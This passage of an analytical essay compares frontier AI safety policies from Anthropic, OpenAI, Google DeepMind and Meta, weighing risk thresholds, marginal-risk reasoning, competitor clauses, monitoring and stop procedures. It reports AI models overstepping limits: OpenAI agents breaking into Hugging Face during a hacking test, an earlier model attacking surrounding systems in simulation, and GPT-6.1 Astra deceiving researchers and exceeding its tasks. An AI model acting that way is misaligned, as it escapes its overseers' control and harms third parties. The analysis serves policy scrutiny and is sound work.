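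The standard of evidence limits the appendix further. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. Companies guard the details of unreleased models, so "clear evidence" that nobody else is close may be almost impossible to get. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

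### Decisions that rest on marginal risk

Anthropic still has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must follow an extra procedure when it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and it justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small.

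The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with power over board appointments, as well as approval from the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy.

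These are real constraints, but neither absolute nor marginal risk has a ceiling like HSE's upper limits. Anthropic's rule is closer to the Dutch orientation value for group risk, which a local council could exceed if it explained why. However, a Dutch council could compare its decision with a line on a graph, and Anthropic's rule provides no such line. The general objection to marginal limits, that many small additions can make a large total, also applies here.

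### Anthropic's defence

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that parts of the original policy worked. Having to meet ASL-3 led the company to build better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

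The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but an uncertain result is a weak basis for asking everyone else to do the same.

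Governments also moved slowly. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND describes its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but doing so would have defeated their purpose.

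The central argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If the most careful developer pauses development to build safeguards and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Keeping a promise to pause could therefore make the world more dangerous. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

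Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that can admit to a risk without having to pause may describe the risk more honestly.

The collective-action argument is coherent, but it depends on facts that Anthropic cannot easily establish. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3.0% if every company carries on, and 3.2% if Anthropic stops and less careful companies take over its customers and researchers. Stopping would then do harm. But Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals hurry. If they would slow down without it, the chance might fall to 2.8%, and stopping would help. Anthropic has to estimate which case is real, and it has a financial interest in concluding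 that it should carry on.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same weeks, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The timing might lead readers to suspect that government pressure contributed to the weaker text.

Nothing in the policy or the announcement suggests that the Pentagon dispute caused the change. When Anthropic blames an "anti-regulatory political climate", it is complaining that the federal government has not regulated AI, which has little to do with military contracts. Its rules on what customers may do with its models are in a separate usage policy, which version 3.0 did not rewrite. Williams and Freund explain the change without mentioning the Pentagon. The coincidence of dates is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic's stated reasons would have applied without the dispute.

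### Reactions to the February change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and pausing to keep it would have been a credible warning. A Risk Report that finds the danger too high and then justifies release will not have the same effect. They were less worried than some others because they had always doubted Anthropic would pause.

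They compare three choices Anthropic had, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the competitor clause to avoid its obligations, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the competitor clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't. Under version 3.0 Anthropic may still rely on marginal risk, so that temptation remains, but it now has to publish its reasoning.

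Their main criticism is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest commitments that would place little burden on the company and do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also say that a company whose central argument is about collective action ought to push harder for regulation. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

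Heidy Khlaaf's criticism was harsher. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current models do, and that the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, challenges the collective-action argument itself in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic's policy also commits it to press for regulation, so the disagreement is over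 how much the company has done.

### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Its risk rating for automated research also rose from "very low" to "low". The August assessment covered newer models, chiefly Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic called Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its August rating for misalignment on a chain of eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that monitoring would probably catch much of the rest. It lists four ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment that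 appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The policy gives no probability for either rating, or for the "reliably low" risk that is the goal of the industry-wide recommendations. "Low" is a higher risk than "very low", but a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by half or by a factor of a hundred. Anthropic also says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it, so the ratings specify neither the size of the harm nor its frequency.

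The lack of numbers matters most where Anthropic combines several judgements. It concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two of which make it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each judgement started from even odds. If the four lines are independent, together they imply a chance of about 0.2%. If they all rest on the same information, the chance stays near 10%. Both results could be called "very unlikely", but they differ by a factor of more than 40.

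Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern it. A reactor's accident frequency also depends on its design and operators, so regulators estimate the risk of a particular plant with particular safeguards. A better reason for avoiding numbers is that nobody can yet estimate them well for AI, but the words used instead are uncertain too, and they hide how uncertain they are.

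### METR's review of the February report

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of the February report that covers automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the problem lay in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of the work.

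METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests since the model's release and because nobody had reported that the model had automated a field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report, whose evidence it thought inadequate. Inadequate evidence would be a more serious fault with a more dangerous model. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

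Outside reviewers' access and freedom to publish have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic reduced the internal audience for completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

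### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated AI research as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This replaced two thresholds from March 2025, the lower of which covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For models at that lower threshold, Anthropic had promised to show how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped this promise along with the threshold.

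After further revisions in April and July, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, for example, a model doing the same work could cost up to $5 million a year.

The other is that AI has at least doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, companies in a normal year would use three times as much computing and their algorithms would become three times as efficient, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9. Twice that pace means two normal years of progress in one year, and because growth compounds, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. The old sixfold buffer, which would have lasted ten months at the normal rate, would last only about five.

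The pace of progress itself must double, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. The July revision also requires the new pace to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Suppose the fastest pace was 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and progress without AI tools would by now have slowed to 5. If the actual pace is still 10, AI has doubled progress, but the threshold is not met until the pace reaches 20. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without speeding up. The change also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic was getting close to it.

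Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

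METR was also carrying out a deeper assessment with access to confidential data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

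Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate because faster rivals are part of the danger, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

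On 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling is enough under the July text.

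Some of Anthropic's duties remain unclear. Its duties to delay under the competitor appendix, and to obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted report, depend on it having a "highly capable" model. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has, those duties may not yet apply. Even when they do, crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The threshold is the most precise number in any version of the policy, but nobody can measure the underlying quantity accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

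### The MisAnthropic Statement and the November pause

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale on the stock market, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

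*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, campaigners who want to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. A few run their own AI companies. The signatories disagree so much about AI that they are unlikely to share a single reason for objecting to Anthropic.

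The statement gives no details of the weakened pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety was referring to the February change, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if others did not. "Weakened" is a fair description of that change, but "quietly" is not, since Anthropic published a long explanation the same day and said openly that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. "Quietly" better fits the earlier period, when Anthropic let people believe that a promise with an escape clause was unconditional.

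Less than two weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November in an essay, where he also proposed legislation to slow the whole industry (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The pause is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic dropped its promise because it never meant to stop. It also weakens Anthropic's case a little, because the company has now paused alone, at least for general releases, after saying it could not promise to do so. A halt to general release is much narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. Anthropic chose when to start this pause, and its policy has no threshold for ending a voluntary pause. In October it had promised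 a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

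## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its first frontier AI safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if the model rated medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. In practice these levels were capability thresholds. A model rated medium for cybersecurity, for example, might halve the time that skilled attackers needed for key hacking tasks. OpenAI called the levels "speculative".

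It rewrote the policy in April 2025. These are the main changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Severe harm or death of "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
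| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or below after safeguards | A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too |
| How OpenAI tests safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assesses each safeguard separately |

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because it did not use them to run the policy. Models had needed a rating of medium or below to be released, which is the same as a rating below high, so removing the two levels changed little. The important change was to how a model with dangerous abilities could qualify for release.

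Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI tested a model rated High with and without its safeguards, and could release it if the safeguards lowered the rating to Medium. In 2025 OpenAI called this method flawed. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if a determined user could trick it into answering. OpenAI now leaves the High rating in place and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. This is a better way to study safeguards, but the release decision now depends on a judgement instead of a test score.

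OpenAI also changed some capability thresholds, loosening the one for biological weapons and tightening the one for cybersecurity. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could help anyone create a known biological weapon. The 2025 Critical threshold covers only highly dangerous new threats and models that can make a weapon without human help. In cybersecurity, a Critical model originally had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 threshold requires this only in many well-protected critical systems, so a less capable model can reach it.

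OpenAI now classifies a model as Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, though Anthropic measures progress differently.

### Thousands of deaths, at no stated frequency

The 2025 text replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people and kept the dollar figure. It also dropped a remark that catastrophic risk includes existential risk, but this didn't change the scope, since human extinction would kill thousands. OpenAI said it had set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles smaller harms in other ways.

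OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets the policy's definition of severe and is also plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2023, OpenAI defined critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 on the ground that the risks did not fit its criteria. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls this argument unconvincing. The post accepts that many of the remedies must come from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

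The definition doesn't include a frequency, whereas the American reactor committee specified one for its serious accidents. OpenAI describes High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm, but it doesn't say how likely that harm is allowed to be once the safeguards are in place.

### Checking "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's senior staff, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. It uses a report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and an assessment of the remaining risk. OpenAI also sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

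To check the result, an outsider would need an estimate of how often the model will lead to severe harm, and a limit to compare it with. For misuse, the estimate depends on how many people try to cause such harm with the model each year, what share of them get past the safeguards, and how likely those people are to succeed. The outsider would also have to subtract the harm that these people would have caused without the model.

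OpenAI has published a figure close to the second of these quantities for a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year try to use Astra for a devastating cyberattack, and that a group that gets its help has a 1% chance of succeeding. If each group tries one jailbreak, with an 8.5% chance of working, the expected frequency of severe harm is 0.0085 a year, or about once in 120 years. If each group tries 20 jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, 83% of the groups get help, and the expected frequency is 0.083 a year, or about once in 12 years. Monitoring and account bans, which OpenAI also uses, would lower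 both frequencies. But the same refusal rate is consistent with frequencies that differ by a factor of about ten, and OpenAI has not published a maximum acceptable frequency to compare them with.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, praises the 2025 version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and for taking seriously the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it also makes a related complaint that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

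### The competitor clause

The 2025 version also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework itself adds that OpenAI will share information to show that its safeguards are more protective.

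OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The argument is sound for some kinds of misuse. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and those on an equally capable rival model stop only 20%, attackers will use the rival's model, and OpenAI's extra strictness will mostly inconvenience honest users.

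It works much less well for misaligned models. If a rival's model might escape human control, an escape by OpenAI's model would be no less harmful, and the two risks add up. Yet the clause covers all the safeguards in the affected area, including those against misalignment.

The fourth condition is also weak. In the example, OpenAI could let its safeguards fall from 95% to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. If several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, and the clause does limit how far its safeguards can fall, but it doesn't require OpenAI to restore them if the rival improves. Anthropic's current appendix, by contrast, adds commitments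 when rivals are careful.

The news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly and noted that critics already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards.

Competitors' models also affect OpenAI's decisions when nobody invokes the clause. When judging whether safeguards are sufficient, the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This baseline changes as those companies release new models, which exposes OpenAI to the problem that Koessler and colleagues described, in which each developer treats the others' risks as a reason to accept its own. OpenAI fixed the baseline for one of its capability thresholds, measuring a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so that rival models cannot make a new one look harmless.

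### A second definition of catastrophe

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would therefore be severe under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework, unless it also gravely injured thousands or did enormous economic damage.

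The governance framework covers persuasion again, now called harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and has not yet set capability tiers for it. The framework uses three tiers for the other risks. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

This document comes closer to a risk threshold than the older one. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm, and that it will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It must also record why it found the risk acceptable and what might later invalidate that conclusion. But the document gives no figure for either the probability or the acceptable level.

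### The first Critical model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard". It had not written that standard, and had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security controls and continued others.

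The measures still delayed training and required more computing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advice of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to "expect the unexpected". He told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

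On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In a simulation of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after its first warning.

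The capability threshold led to delays, tighter security and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, although the training pause was also a response to the break-in. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its posts on these decisions. But it worked out the requirements for a Critical model while that model was waiting for release. A nuclear operator would normally expect the regulator to set the standard before the reactor was ready.

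### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to work much better without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

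OpenAI based this decision on a standard for how the model behaved. A capability threshold cannot explain it, since OpenAI had released a Critical model only weeks before. Under the 2025 framework, one way to argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. In its September post, OpenAI also promised a very high standard of alignment for models with Astra's hacking abilities. Neither text gives a number, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail.

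It is harder to say whether the decision shows a limit holding under competition. OpenAI gave up a product it wanted to sell, in a market where it was releasing models at what Gangwar calls "breakneck speed". But it gave up less because it had other new models. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more GPT-6 models a week before the announcement, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after the Hugging Face incident another would have been very damaging, so a company with no safety policy might have made the same choice.

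The shelving is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff or leaders can stop a release, but only weak evidence that the published framework can lead them to. Stronger evidence of this would be OpenAI holding back a model for months because the chance of a rare disaster was too high, even though customers wanted the model and it behaved well in ordinary use.

### Rules for training

On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published guidelines for the period before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models grow. The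 guidelines partly address an earlier criticism by Feakins and colleagues that AI researchers leave the safety argument until just before release.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes some real checks in the procedure. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders from research and safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The veto is a stronger check than the 2025 framework provides, since that framework lets OpenAI's leaders approve a release without the advisory group, but everyone who can use the veto works for OpenAI.

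In November OpenAI described its safeguards at each stage, from research to public release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now train without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

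That figure covers only the last step. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and gave its teams another 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. If those targets still apply, a problem that does not trigger an automatic stop could continue for about an hour before anyone gives the 35-second order. Both figures are useful because OpenAI can measure whether it meets them. They limit how long a model may misbehave, but they don't measure how likely it is to do serious damage in that time.

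OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together, and in September that it was working on a framework for the training rules. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a revised version, so the April 2025 text still seems to be in force. Much of what OpenAI now requires of its most capable models is therefore spread across blog posts.

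### Thresholds for every developer

OpenAI has meanwhile asked for rules that would bind its rivals as well. In September, its head of global affairs called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

In a later post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and more capable themselves. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going on. The first check would be of how well people can monitor the model.

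Their stated reason is that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. Anthropic cited the same collective-action problem when it dropped its promise to pause. A shared threshold addresses this problem better than the competitor clause, because an enforced threshold would make a careless developer stop, while the clause gives other developers a reason to relax their own safeguards.

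OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing it. It suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower figure. Developers could calculate perplexity with little computation and compare results, provided they all used the same text and counted words the same way.

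Perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of hacking skill. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out attacks without making it better at predicting text, so a dangerous model could stay below a perplexity-based threshold. Evaluators would have to detect it with the other tests, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable after safeguards are applied.

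## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Magic: uplift and test scores as limits

Google DeepMind and Meta base their limits mainly on "uplift", the amount by which a model improves an attacker's chances. Elon Musk's xAI and the coding-model start-up Magic set numerical limits on test results instead. xAI deleted its numbers in June 2026.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

To set a critical capability level, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has five of these levels.

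| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at that scale |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause additional expected harm at that scale |
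| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Expected harm takes probability into account, so the first three levels are closer to a risk threshold than a description of a skill alone would be. But they don't specify how much additional expected harm is too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, had acknowledged this kind of problem a year earlier. If a threshold refers to a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, somebody has to quantify "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count.

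The last level is stricter about cost than Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model that could replace all the researchers at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

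When a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case and reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" before releasing it. For misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", which is like the British ALARP test without HSE's upper limit on risk.

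Google DeepMind also recommends how secure a model should be against theft at each critical level. But it may accept weaker security if that at least matches how other companies protect similar models. Under this test, a company needs to be only as secure as the rivals it chooses for comparison.

### Meta drops most of "uniquely enable"

In its original Frontier AI Framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, meaning a sequence of events that could end in catastrophe. This test was hard to meet, because if two companies' models could each help a group carry out the same attack, on a natural reading neither would uniquely enable it.

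Meta has since replaced the policy. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The original wording below comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

| Tier | Original framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario. Do not release. | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release only with proven safeguards. |
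| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". |

"Uniquely enable" therefore remains only in part of the critical tier. The new tier is easier to reach because it also covers a substantial contribution during development. The response has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", which sounds weaker, but the practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests because the original policy also let Meta resume development once it had found adequate mitigations.

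The online critique *Meta Frontier AI Framework* called the original threshold for cyberattacks very high. A model had to break into a company network with state-of-the-art protection. Under version 2, the network needs only the protection typical of its kind, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta doesn't specify in the scenario how many casualties or how much financial loss would count.

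Meta has also added loss of control. It asks whether people could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in use. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody can foresee.

### Limits on test results

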